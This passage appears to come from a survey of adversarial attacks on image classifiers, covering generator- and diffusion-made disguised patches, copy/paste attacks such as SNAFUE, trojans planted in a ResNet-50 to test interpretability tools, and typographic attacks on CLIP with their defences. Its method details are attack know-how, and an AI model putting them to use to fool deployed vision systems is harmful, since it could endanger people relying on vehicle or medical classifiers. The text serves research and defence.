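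A pixel-level patch, though, is not much better than faint noise at explaining a classifier's mistakes. When Casper and colleagues used such a patch to make a ResNet-50 classify bees as flies, it showed fine, high-frequency patterns and no coherent object. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) also describes early patches as too unrealistic for practical attacks and traces how researchers used generative models to improve them.

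### Searching inside a generator

Casper and colleagues used BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from photographs. After training, changing the generator's internal activations alters shapes and textures in the image, but the remaining layers still make it look roughly like a photograph.

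The attack on a classifier repeats four steps.

1. Generate an image, adding a change δ to the activations at one of the generator's inner layers.
2. Run the remaining layers to get a patch.
3. Distort the patch with random colour shifts, blur, noise, rotation and changes of perspective, and paste it at a random place into a random photograph.
4. Run the classifier, compute the loss for the target class, and follow the gradient back through the classifier, the pasting and the generator to adjust δ.

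In one formula, the attack solves

minimise over δ: the average over x, t, l of [ L( C(A(x, δ, t, l)), target ) + R( A(x, δ, t, l) ) ]

C is the classifier under attack, L is its loss for the target class, and R is a penalty on the feature's appearance. The weights of the generator and the classifier stay fixed. Much of this method comes from Brown and colleagues, but they adjust the patch's pixels directly, while here the generator has to produce every patch.

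### Patch, region and generalized patch

Casper and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the feature into an image. Their patch attack generates a square that covers 1/16 of the image, or 56 × 56 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph.

The region attack works on a generated scene instead of a photograph. It replaces a square block of activations covering an eighth of one generator layer, and the remaining layers blend the new feature into the scene. The block stays in the same place throughout the search.

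The generalized patch attack starts from a finished region attack and compares the scene with and without the inserted feature. It smooths the differences, then cuts out the tenth of the pixels that changed most. The cut-out can have any shape, and an attacker can paste it anywhere in another image.

Patches were generally the most successful of these variants. A fourth variant changed a quarter of the channels across the whole scene, which altered its texture. Casper and colleagues could make it work for all images of one source class but struggled to make it work for images of any class.

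### Making the feature look like something else

A generator that has to produce evidence for "fly" could simply draw a fly, which would teach nobody anything. The penalty R therefore has one term against fine grain and three that disguise the feature:

R(a) = λ₁ · TV(a) + λ₂ · L_D( P(a) ) + λ₃ · H( C′(P(a)) ) − λ₄ · L( C′(P(a)), target )

Here a is the attacked image, P(a) is the patch alone, enlarged to full size, and the λ values set the weight of each term. TV is the total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and it discourages fine patterns. L_D is high when the GAN's discriminator classifies the patch as artificial.

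H is the entropy of the class probabilities from a second classifier, C′. It is high when the probability is spread over many classes and low when it is concentrated on one. A 50–50 split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99–1 split has 0.06. Lowering H therefore pushes the patch to look like one definite thing. The last term has a minus sign, so the search favors patches that C′ is less likely to classify as the target class, without specifying what they should look like instead.

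Casper and colleagues used adversarially trained networks for C′ because this made the patches easier to interpret. This fits the finding of Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues that it is hard to change an adversarially trained network's representation of an image without changing what a person sees.

A disguised patch can still resemble its target. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" clearly shows a crane, and the attacked network classifies it as a crane at full size. But the patch also has some of a pufferfish's colouring and patterning, which may stand out more when the patch is shrunk to a sixteenth of the image and the crane's details fade. Such a patch could work partly as a small picture of its target.

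### How well the features work

Casper and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with their full method and six reduced versions to find out which parts matter. One version left out the generator, others left out some or all of the disguise terms, and the most reduced was the pixel-level method of Brown and colleagues. For each version, they picked random target classes and built patches until they had 250 disguised ones. A patch counted as disguised if the ResNet-50, given the patch alone, did not assign it to the target class. For each patch, they then averaged the ResNet-50's confidence in the target class over 100 photographs.

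The pixel-level patches raised that confidence the least and had the third-lowest rate of successful disguise. Confidence varied widely within every version, largely because the target classes were random. Some of the stronger versions traded disguise for attack strength.

Real photographs of the target class, shrunk to patch size, gave an average confidence of only 0.0024, and pieces cut from the centre of such photographs gave 0.0018, compared with 0.001 for guessing evenly among 1,000 classes. So a small picture of the target class barely raises the classifier's confidence, and an effective patch must contain something that the network weighs much more heavily. The comparison favours the attack, though, because the patches came from a long search and the photographs were not selected. The best of thousands of photographs might do much better than the average one.

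The test of disguise also relies on the attacked network's output rather than people's judgement. As a stand-in for human viewers, Casper and colleagues measured how confidently another network, Inception-v3, classified each patch as the thing it imitated. The full method and the version without the discriminator scored highest on this measure.

If a feature reliably raises the confidence for a class, the network has probably learned to associate the two. Some of these associations were reasonable, such as barber-pole stripes with "barbershop". Another, between "bikini" and a particular type of skin, was harmful. The patches that made the network classify bees as flies showed coloured balls, and Casper and colleagues checked this interpretation by pasting a traffic light into photographs of bees.

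### The printed test

Casper and colleagues built 100 more disguised patches with the full method and printed the ten that had the highest confidence on digital images. They photographed each patch beside nine objects: a backpack, a banana, a bath towel, a lemon, jeans, a spatula, sunglasses, toilet tissue and a toaster. The ResNet-50 classified every object correctly without a patch.

Across the 90 photographs, the classifier's average confidence in the target class was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318. The researchers report that the patches lost less than half of their digital effect in print. This is good evidence that the features still work after being printed and photographed in real lighting, but the standard deviation is as large as the average, so the results were very uneven. The photographs are also not independent, since they share ten patches and nine objects. Those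 patches were the best tenth of the batch.

Casper and colleagues report that the more requirements a patch had to meet at once, such as working on any image, surviving distortion and staying disguised, the less often it succeeded, the longer it took to make and the more patches they had to screen. They estimate that the whole project took under 400 hours of computing, mostly on an older type of graphics processor, but they expect the computing time per patch to be a bottleneck for large-scale adversarial training. The search is also limited to features that the generator can draw.

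### Replacing the style of an image

An attacker can also change visible features without generating a new object. *Unrestricted Adversarial Samples Based on Non-semantic Feature Clusters Substitution* (Zhou, Pei and Zhan, 2022) started from groups of features that a classifier associates with a class although they do not define it. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier labelled a picture of a forest with no animals as "deer".

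Their attack gives one image the style of another, such as its colours and textures, while keeping the objects' shapes. To choose the style, they trained one network on the robust training set of Ilyas and colleagues and another on the non-robust set. They then looked for an image of the target class whose style both networks assigned to that class with high confidence. They changed the attacked image until the mean and standard deviation of its activations, in several layers of a VGG19 network, matched those of the style image. A second loss term kept the attacked image close to the original.

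This changed the label of 95.9% of images on an ordinary ResNet-18, compared with 99.0% for PGD. Against a network trained adversarially on PGD images, it succeeded on 78.3%, compared with 53.9% for PGD. Attacks aimed at a specific wrong label succeeded less often on the ResNet-18, at 64.6% on average. Their success ranged from about 46% for cars to about 91% for frogs, which have a more distinctive style.

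Zhou and colleagues say that people can still recognise the objects, but they did not measure this. Measuring it matters because no perturbation budget limits the change. In one of their tests, the success rate rose from 51% to 86% as they strengthened the style, but the images also became harder to recognise. Some of the most successful images may therefore no longer count as adversarial.

### Diffusion models can hide the feature again

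Most recent attacks use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, instead of a GAN. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, give two reasons: GANs produce poorer images when an attacker interferes with them, and diffusion models can be steered in a well-understood way. At each step, the attacker can add the gradient that raises a classifier's probability for the target class.

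Diffusion models are now also used to make adversarial patches. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes four diffusion-based attacks on object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a scene. One applies random transformations during the search so that the patch still works when printed, and another preserves a style the user chooses.

However, a better generator does not guarantee a visible feature. Collins and colleagues found that steering with an ordinary classifier's gradient produces almost the same picture as no steering. The pictures differ by a faint perturbation of the familiar kind, because a tiny change to a natural image is usually enough to produce the target classification.

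They made two main changes to get visible features back. They averaged the classifier's scores over several altered copies of the image, which cancels much of the faint signal. They also gave the diffusion model a prompt that names both classes. To make a burger that a classifier calls a banana, the generator follows

ε(x) + (1 − μ) · ω · v_burger + μ · ρ · v_both

where ε(x) is the model's estimate of the noise in the image when it has no prompt. The term v_burger is the change that the prompt "burger" makes to this estimate, and v_both is the change made by "banana and burger". The numbers ω and ρ set the strength of each prompt. The attacker raises μ, which starts at 0.2, if the classifier does not yet give the target label.

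A ResNet-50 mislabeled 99.3% of 2,000 images generated to fool it into choosing a class similar to the true one. The average error rate across nine classifiers, including the ResNet-50, was 68.2%, compared with 17.6% for PGD and 45.7% for steering with the classifier's gradient alone. Each image took about 103 seconds to make on a high-end graphics card. When Collins and colleagues attacked a large vision transformer using random target classes, the images contained artifacts, which they concluded had inflated the success rate.

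The prompt also makes it less clear what counts as fooling the classifier. A picture of a burger with banana-like parts shows what the classifier responds to, but a person may reasonably see some banana in it too.

### New pictures of the same object

Another approach keeps the object and lets everything else vary. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, fine-tuned a diffusion model on pictures of one particular thing, such as a long-eared corgi, in many poses and settings. They then sampled new images from

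p_adv(x) ∝ p_victim(x) · p_object(x)

p_victim is high for images that the classifier assigns to the target class, and p_object is high for images that look like the corgi, so a likely sample has to do both. If p_object covers only small variations of one photograph, the two hardly overlap. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, spreading it out brings it closer to p_victim.

Zhang and colleagues tested 26 objects with 30 target classes each. For every pair, they drew ten samples and kept the best. The ResNet-50 gave the target label to 97.8% of the chosen images, compared with 59.2% when the same method started from a single photograph. In a user study of similarity to the original object, the attack scored 0.97 out of 1 when ties went to the sample with the lowest target confidence, and 0.88 when they went to the one with the highest. The single-photograph version scored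 0.80.

The images rarely fooled other networks. Even for the highest-confidence samples, the best-performing other network ranked the target class in its top five only 11.5% of the time. Much of what fools the ResNet-50 is therefore probably specific to that network. Zhang and colleagues describe the adversarial signal as hidden in small changes of pose, viewpoint or background that a person would struggle to name. The attack is stronger than that of Casper and colleagues but less useful for explaining the classifier.

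### A second object in the background

Strong steering tends to damage the object the image is supposed to show. Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* by adding a second, less prominent object, the "carrier", to the background. They used the FLUX image generator on 600 pairs, combining 20 subjects with 30 target classes.

The carrier helps because the attack rescales the classifier's gradient to a fixed overall length at each step. Suppose the gradient has length 3 in the subject's region and 4 in the rest of the image. The whole gradient has length 5, so after rescaling to length 1 the subject's part is 0.6. If a carrier adds a region with length 12, the whole has length 13, and the subject's part shrinks to 0.23. (This assumes that adding the carrier leaves the other two lengths unchanged.)

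Jiang and colleagues compared carriers that only resemble the target class, such as a minivan for "ambulance", with carriers that belong to it, such as an actual ambulance. They either pasted the subject onto a generated background or had FLUX repaint the background around it. They then partly reversed the generation process and ran it forward again with the classifier's gradient added.

| Attack | Target label from the attacked ResNet-50 | Target in the top five of other networks (average of five) | Target in the ResNet-50's top five before the attack |
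|---|---|---|---|
| No carrier | 93.3% | 2.2% | – |
| Pasted subject, look-alike carrier | 96.5% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Pasted subject, target-class carrier | 98.0% | 34.2% | 25.0% |
| Repainted background, look-alike carrier | 95.0% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Repainted background, target-class carrier | 99.7% | 52.1% | 46.3% |

The row without a carrier is Zhang and colleagues' method, rebuilt on FLUX. When Jiang and colleagues steered ten times as hard, that attack and both target-class versions reached 100% success, but they changed the subject by different amounts. The similarity between the subject before and after the attack, measured by a separate vision network, was 0.79 without a carrier, 0.93 for pasted subjects and 0.98 with a repainted background.

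They also adapted NatADiff to the same subjects. In 191 of the 600 pairs of clean and attacked images, a segmentation program failed to find the subject in at least one image, and in 157 of these it failed on the clean one. Features of the target had merged into the subject, so a teapot took on parts of a ladybird or a ram. This is a hard test for NatADiff, which was designed to show a class rather than one particular object.

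To check whether the classifier used the carrier, Jiang and colleagues painted it white in 1,130 successful images with pasted subjects. The ResNet-50 stopped giving the target label in 597 of them (52.8%), though the white rectangle itself may have caused some of these changes. In the rest, enough of the adversarial signal lay outside the carrier to keep the target label.

Three people then judged all 5,400 attacked images without knowing how they were made. For each image, they chose the primary subject from four options: the true subject, the target class and two unrelated classes. The majority chose the true subject for 5,398 images. This is the most thorough human check among these attacks, and it shows that the main object stays recognisable.

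A successful attack does not always mean the classifier is wrong, because the annotators did not have to say whether the target was also present. With a target-class carrier it usually is, and "ambulance" is a fair answer for a cat with an ambulance behind it. On the five other networks, the target was already among the top five answers for about 36% of the clean images with such carriers. Among images with repainted backgrounds whose clean version did not have the target in the top five, the attack still put it there 23.2% of the time, averaged over both kinds of carrier. Look-alike carriers are the better test of whether a visible feature can mislead a classifier, and images with them fooled the ResNet-50 almost every time but rarely fooled other networks.

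## Can natural objects, printed words and neuron descriptions fool a classifier?

Someone who can describe what a classifier responds to can attack it by pasting that thing into a photograph. If researchers think a network treats red stitching as evidence for a shark, pasting a baseball into a picture of a whale should push the label towards "shark". If it doesn't, their description is wrong or incomplete. Researchers call this a copy/paste attack. It tests the description more strictly than a generator-made patch does, because a long search can leave fine details in a generated patch that are what actually changes the label, whereas nobody has tuned the pixels of an ordinary photograph of a baseball.

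### The baseball and the whale

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, found the baseball by mapping a network's activations. They ran a million ImageNet training images through InceptionV1, a convolutional network, and recorded the activations at one random position in each image. A program arranged these million lists of numbers on a plane, with similar lists close together. The researchers divided the plane into a grid and averaged the lists in each cell. For each average, they used gradient steps to generate a small picture that would produce similar activations. One region of the map shows animal heads, and the cells below it show fur, then legs, ground, beaches and water.

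They also estimated which classes each cell supports. The contribution of a list of activations h to class c is roughly

h · ∇ₕ( score of c )

where the gradient ∇ₕ gives the rate at which the class score rises with each activation. An activation of 2 with a rate of 0.5 contributes 1.0, and an activation of 3 with a rate of −0.2 contributes −0.6, so together they raise the score by 0.4.

To compare two similar classes, Carter and colleagues sorted the cells by how much more they support one class than the other. In a comparison of "scuba diver" with "snorkel", a round, shiny metal shape appeared on the "scuba diver" side. By itself, that shape supports "steam locomotive" most strongly, so the network apparently uses its locomotive detector to find air tanks. In a comparison of "great white shark" with "grey whale", one detector on the shark side responded both to the red stitching on a baseball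 and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top label to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

The map also gave some idea of how strong an attack would be. In a comparison of "wok" and "frying pan", noodles lay on the "wok" side but near the middle, and pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan had a smaller effect.

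Carter and colleagues then tried ten patches for each attack on 1,000 training images of the source class. About 2 in 5 images changed to the target class, or about 1 in 2 when they chose the best corner and size for each image. They compared every attack with a patch of random noise, because any patch can change a label by covering part of the object. They tested only one network, found no such patch from many class comparisons, and say that the optimised patches of Brown and colleagues work far more reliably.

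Casper and colleagues used the same kind of attack. After their generated patches had shown coloured balls, they pasted a traffic light into photographs of bees. The ResNet-50 labelled one photograph "bee" with 55% confidence, but labelled it "fly" with 97% confidence when it included the traffic light.

### An automatic search for natural patches

In each of these cases a person studied pictures, guessed what they had in common and tried out objects by hand. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated this process with SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings; an embedding is a representation). They attacked a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. For one pair of classes, such as when the attacker wants the network to label photocopiers as printers, the search has four steps.

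1. Generate 30 disguised patches with BigGAN, much as for the bees and flies, that produce the target class when pasted anywhere in an image of the source class. Keep the ten most effective.
2. Run each of these ten patches through the attacked network by itself and record its representation. Do the same for a pool of 265,457 natural images, which include objects, scenes and surface textures.
3. Compare the two sets of representations by cosine similarity, and pick the 300 natural images closest to any of the ten generated patches. Skip every image for which the network ranks the target class among its ten likeliest labels.
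4. Paste each of the 300 images at random positions into the 50 validation photographs of the source class. Keep the ten that raise the network's confidence in the target class the most.

Step 3 saves computation by picking out photographs with nearly the same representation as an effective patch. These are good candidates, but their effect may differ when they are only one part of a larger picture, so step 4 is still needed. Trying every image in the pool on all 50 photographs would take more than 13 million classifier runs for each pair of classes, while trying only 300 images takes 15,000. Most of the computing time goes into generating the patches, which takes about 61,000 trial insertions per pair.

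Casper and colleagues also gave less weight to activations that varied a lot among the ten generated patches, since those are unlikely to be what makes the patches work. The weight is 1 − (standard deviation / mean), or zero if that is negative. An activation with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75, and one with a mean of 0.4 and the same standard deviation gets zero.

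As a first test, they tried to reproduce every successful copy/paste attack on ImageNet networks that they knew of, nine in all, including three by Carter and colleagues. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine, and in most cases the patches showed features like those that people had found by hand. (They also mention an earlier hand-made attack, meant to make traffic lights look like flies to the network, that had failed.)

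### Patches between similar classes

Casper and colleagues paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet source classes with the five target classes that the network most often confused with it. They tested ten natural patches for each of the 5,000 pairs, or 50,000 in total. They counted a patch as successful if it produced the target label in at least half of the source photographs, after subtracting the photographs that already had that label without a patch. Of the 50,000 patches, 3,451 (6.9%) succeeded. At least one patch succeeded for 963 of the 5,000 pairs (about 19%).

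The control patches were cut from the centres of real photographs of the target class and screened in the same proportion as the SNAFUE patches. Of these, 10.4% succeeded. SNAFUE patches, which were meant to show something other than the target, succeeded about two thirds as often. If a control patch showing an elephant is pasted over part of a hippopotamus and the network outputs "elephant", the label describes something that is really in the image. The 10.4% therefore measures how often a patch covering about 15% of the image can change the label simply by showing the target. An attacker who only wanted to change the label would do better with a picture of the target, but that would reveal nothing new about the network.

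The control does not measure how often a patch would succeed by chance. The network already confused the target classes with the source, so some of the photographs must have been close to the border between the two classes, and covering part of them with almost any picture might have changed the label. The study lacks a comparison with randomly chosen photographs screened in the same way as the SNAFUE patches. Carter and colleagues used noise patches as a simpler control of this kind. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, and the researchers appear to have used the same 50 to choose patches and to score them, so the success rates of both the attack and the control are probably a little too high.

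Many of the successful patches are easy to describe. Patches showing cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, and patches showing young children made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles. Casper and colleagues attribute these two errors to the training photographs, in which cats presumably appear with cartons and children with tricycles. Other patches seem to work because of how the network represents images. Black and white birds changed the label to "killer whale", parallel lines to "spatula", and red or orange cars to "fiddler crab".

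Other results were less clear. Pictures of African elephants got past the filter and made the classifier label hippopotamuses as "Indian elephant", an unsurprising association. The patches that made it label redbones as vizslas (both are reddish-brown dogs) shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, so a person could not tell which features mattered. The researchers also tried to automate the description, using one model to caption each patch and ChatGPT to summarise the captions. The summaries mentioned the cats and the children but missed the colours and the stripes.

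### Patches between unrelated classes

The same method mostly failed when the classes had little in common. Casper and colleagues paired ten kinds of clothing with ten traffic-related objects, such as fire engines and street signs. They chose these classes because clothing often appears with people, and a vehicle's vision system that misses a pedestrian is dangerous. Only one of the 1,000 natural patches from these 100 pairs produced the target label in at least half of the source photographs, though 54% fooled the network on at least one.

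The generated patches for the same pairs usually worked on more than half of the photographs. The network therefore has a weakness, but the search found almost no ordinary object that exploits it. The pool may not contain the right object, or the generated patches may rely on details that no ordinary object has. If they rely on such details, a person who describes a generated patch as coloured balls has described only part of what the network responds to. The 97% result with the traffic light is good evidence for that particular description because it used a real object, but it is not evidence for the descriptions of other patches.

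### Can people find a planted flaw?

Nobody knows every weakness of an ordinary network, so there is no way to tell how many a method has missed. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, solved this problem by planting weaknesses of their own. They altered a small fraction of the ImageNet images and trained a ResNet-50 for two more passes over the dataset, so that certain triggers would produce a chosen wrong label. They planted twelve of these backdoors, also known as trojans, four of each of three types.

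| Type of trigger | Example | How often the four triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | A smiley emoji produces "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole image | The texture of elephant skin produces "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object naturally in the scene | A fork produces "cicada" | 31–43% |

They then tested nine methods that generate or select pictures to show what makes a network choose a given class, including the generator-based patches, SNAFUE and the pixel-level patches of Brown and colleagues. For each trojan, participants saw a method's ten best pictures and chose the trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 people judged each method, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine methods together, for a total of 1,000 people.

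The generator-based patches and SNAFUE were among the best methods, but no single method led people to the right answer more than half the time. Random guessing would give 12.5%. People scored highest when they saw all the methods together, though the lead was not statistically significant. No method helped people find the style triggers.

These scores probably overstate how well the methods work. Participants chose from eight options, while an engineer looking for an unknown flaw has no such list. Casper and colleagues also warn that training tends to make the link between a trigger and its label unusually strong, so real flaws may be harder to find. The study also used only twelve triggers, and its results may depend on the details of the survey.

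In the same study, pictures generated to activate the output neuron of the target class helped people more than pictures for ten inner neurons that strongly influence that class. The researchers suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that the pictures for individual neurons also showed features unrelated to the trigger.

They also tested 16 methods that highlight the pixels behind a decision. On images that contained the trigger, most located it little better than a simple edge detector did.

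### Written words and CLIP

An attacker can use a pen and a piece of paper to fool a classifier built on CLIP. CLIP, which OpenAI announced in early 2021, consists of an image network and a text network trained on pairs of images and captions. Training makes the representations of a matching image and caption similar and those of mismatched pairs different. To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes one caption for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose caption has the highest cosine similarity with the image. The user can choose any set of classes without further training.

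Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found neurons in CLIP that respond to an idea in several forms. One responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read and suggested attacking it with written text.

OpenAI describes a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Dollar signs on a picture of a poodle made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. According to the news site The Decoder, CLIP also classified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod, and the word "pizza" made it classify a dog as a pizza. OpenAI calls these typographic attacks.

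The attack is based on the claim that a written word changes the model's representation in much the same way as a picture of the thing it names. Goh and colleagues tested this by turning single words into images, feeding them to CLIP's image network and subtracting the average representation over many words from each result. The nearest neighbours of "France" were words like "French" and "Paris". In some cases, the representation of "King" minus that of "Man" plus that of "Woman" gave that of "Queen". For words in non-Latin scripts such as Arabic or Chinese, they found no sign that this CLIP model linked the word to its meaning, so a label in one of those scripts should be a much weaker attack on it.

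It is debatable whether CLIP is making a mistake here. "iPod" is the wrong answer for a user who wants to know what the object is, but the picture does contain that word, and the classifier can only choose from the captions it is given. If none of them mentions a note, both "iPod" and "apple" match part of the picture. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Dyslexify* that CLIP's image network represents both the written word and the object. They wrote a wrong class name on each picture in a set of 100 ImageNet classes, then trained linear classifiers on the activations of each layer. By the last layer, a linear classifier could identify the written word with more than 99% accuracy in every model they tested. The accuracy of another, trained to identify the object, rose gradually through the layers. So information about the apple is still present in the network, but the word has more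 influence on the final comparison with the captions.

In the SCAM benchmark, the accuracy of 99 vision-language models fell by 26% on average under typographic attack. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of attacks on household robots, describes SCAM as the largest collection of real-world typographic attacks so far and reports its finding that text added by computer has much the same effect as real handwriting.

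### Switching off the parts that respond to text

An explanation of how written text fools a classifier can also be tested by removing the part of the network thought to be responsible and checking whether the attack gets weaker. Hufe and colleagues did this with CLIP's vision transformers. These networks collect information from the image patches in an extra entry called the class token, which becomes the image's representation. Units called attention heads set how much each patch contributes to it. Using linear classifiers, the researchers found that information about written words appears abruptly in the second half of the layers, and that the attention heads add it to the class token.

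To find the heads responsible, the researchers wrote text along the bottom edge of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went to that strip. Most heads gave it no extra attention, but a few gave it far more than average. Starting with the highest-scoring head, the method switches off each head's contribution to the class token if this improves accuracy on pictures with misleading text. It stops before accuracy on ordinary pictures has fallen by one percentage point. In every model, this switched off at most about 10% of the heads.

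Accuracy on images from 100 ImageNet classes with misleading text added rose by up to 22 points. Hufe and colleagues also turned the selected heads up and down instead of switching them off. The attack worked better as these heads attended more to the image patches, and worse as they attended more to the class token. This is strong evidence that the heads carry the written word to the output. The researchers also showed that typographic attacks work on a medical model for diagnosing skin lesions, and that their defence substantially reduces the problem.

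In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for the same heads without using labelled images. They trained a sparse autoencoder-like network on each attention module in the last fifth of the layers, with a separate set of directions for each head. For each direction, they collected the images that activate it most. If these images look alike, for example because they all show cats, the direction probably represents an object. If they share only some printed text, it probably represents text. They classed a head as a text head if most of its directions seemed to represent text. They also used gradients to measure how much the text in an image contributes to each direction. They then redirected the text heads' attention away from the image patches.

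The table shows the average accuracy over five CLIP models. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are sets of photographs of objects with misleading written labels, and in the last set an image-editing model added the text. Defense-Prefix is an earlier method that learns an extra piece of text to add to the captions.

| Defence | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
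| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Hufe and colleagues, rerun | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Hufe and colleagues, own figures | 81.0% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | – |
| Liu and colleagues, similarity score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, gradient score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

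All the defences recover much of the lost accuracy. Liu and colleagues have the best results on three of the four attacks, but Hufe and colleagues' own figures, based on more data, are slightly better on PAINT. Accuracy on ordinary images falls only slightly on average, but it falls by 2.9 points on the largest model. Liu and colleagues reduced this loss to 0.4 points by suppressing a text head only when its output was unusually large for the image, which also weakened the protection.

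A CLIP model that ignores writing should be worse at any task that depends on signs, labels or documents. The column for ordinary images reflects little of this loss, because classifying objects barely tests the ability to read. Hufe and colleagues recommend their models for uses where the danger of manipulation outweighs the value of reading text.

### Word lists from neurons

Carter and colleagues looked at pictures and guessed which objects to paste. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) used a program to describe CLIP's neurons in words, then used those descriptions to produce adversarial images in bulk.

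A neuron's effect on CLIP's output is hard to measure directly. Its own contribution to the final representation is negligible, and switching it off changes little because other neurons hold the same information. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore calculated what each neuron contributes through all the attention heads in later layers. They found that a neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. This effect points in nearly the same direction each time, so a single direction in the representation, scaled for each image, describes it well.

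CLIP represents captions in the same space as images, so a neuron's direction can be translated into words. An algorithm approximates the direction as a weighted sum of the representations of up to 128 words, chosen from 30,000 common English words. For one neuron, the top words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images it affected most showed cars and boats. A neuron that covers several concepts may be a sign of superposition. The concepts may be more closely related than they look, since Goh and colleagues noticed that such neurons in CLIP often join concepts with a superficial link. For example, one responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

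To make CLIP confuse two classes, the attacker looks for words that share neurons with the wrong class. Let v be the representation of the wrong class's name minus that of the right one, and r_n the direction of neuron n. The program picks the 100 neurons whose directions have the largest dot product with v, positive or negative, and gives each word j the score

w_j = Σ γ_j,n · (v · r_n), summed over these neurons

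where γ_j,n is the weight of word j in the description of neuron n. Suppose a word has weight 0.4 in a neuron with dot product 0.5, and weight 0.1 in another with dot product −0.3. Its score is 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17. A high score means that the word is tied to neurons that push towards the wrong class. In the researchers' own illustration, "elephant" is such a word for "dog", so a picture of a cat with an elephant in it might be classified as a dog.

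A language model then writes short image descriptions that include the right class and as many of the 25 highest-scoring words as possible, but not the wrong class or its synonyms. An image generator turns these descriptions into pictures. The researchers removed by hand any picture that showed the wrong class or lacked the right one.

The experiment used five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and CLIP only had to choose between the two classes in each pair. The table gives the number of pictures out of 100 that fooled CLIP, averaged over three runs, for this method and three baselines: the same procedure with 100 random neurons, word lists based on the effect of switching neurons off, and the words whose representations are closest to v.

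| Right class → wrong class | Random neurons | Switching neurons off | Closest words | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The full method had the highest success rate for every pair. On average, it fooled CLIP about 10% of the time, compared with about 2% for the closest words and less than 1% for random neurons. For birds and frogs, its lead over the closest words is smaller than the variation between runs. The results for the other pairs, especially dogs and deer, are good evidence that the word lists contain information about the network that the class names don't.

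The method is a weak attack, since about nine pictures in ten failed even though CLIP had only two classes to choose from. But it never computes a gradient with respect to an image. All of its success comes from the descriptions, and in heat maps of the successful pictures, the added objects contributed most to the wrong answer. Gandelsman and colleagues also show pictures of stop signs that CLIP classifies as yield signs, but they don't give a success rate.

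They suggest using such attacks to compare methods of interpreting networks, because a better understanding should produce a better attack. The idea is reasonable, but the success rate also depends on the other tools in the chain. The language model may leave out the right class, and the image generator may drop the object meant to fool CLIP. Neurons can also interfere with one another, so in a picture of a bird meant to pass for a frog, a neuron may not activate as described if other neurons respond to something else in the scene. A low success rate can therefore mean that the description is wrong, or only that the picture never showed what it described.

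## Why do adversarial images built on one model fool another?

An attacker who cannot see inside a classifier can build adversarial images on a substitute, their own network that does a similar job, and hope that the images transfer to the target. Unlike the query-based attacks described earlier, this requires no contact with the target until the attacker submits the finished image, so the target's operator sees no run of odd queries beforehand. Transfer is unreliable, though. Several of the generator-made images fooled the targeted ResNet-50 almost every time but rarely fooled other networks.

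### Networks that learn the same fragile patterns

Ilyas and colleagues attribute this transfer to non-robust features. These features are properties of the data, so two networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses such a feature for one network therefore often reverses it for the other.

To test this, they trained five architectures on the fixed-target training set they had built by attacking an ordinary ResNet-50. They measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test photographs, which indicates how well that architecture learns the patterns the ResNet-50 relies on. They also counted how often the ResNet-50's adversarial images fooled ordinarily trained networks of the same five architectures. The images more often fooled the architectures that learned more from the perturbations.

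At Nakkiran's suggestion, they repeated the comparison with targeted attacks, counting a success only when the second network predicted the chosen wrong class, and found the same pattern. This is more convincing because a perturbation can make a network misclassify an image in many ways but will rarely produce one particular wrong class by accident.

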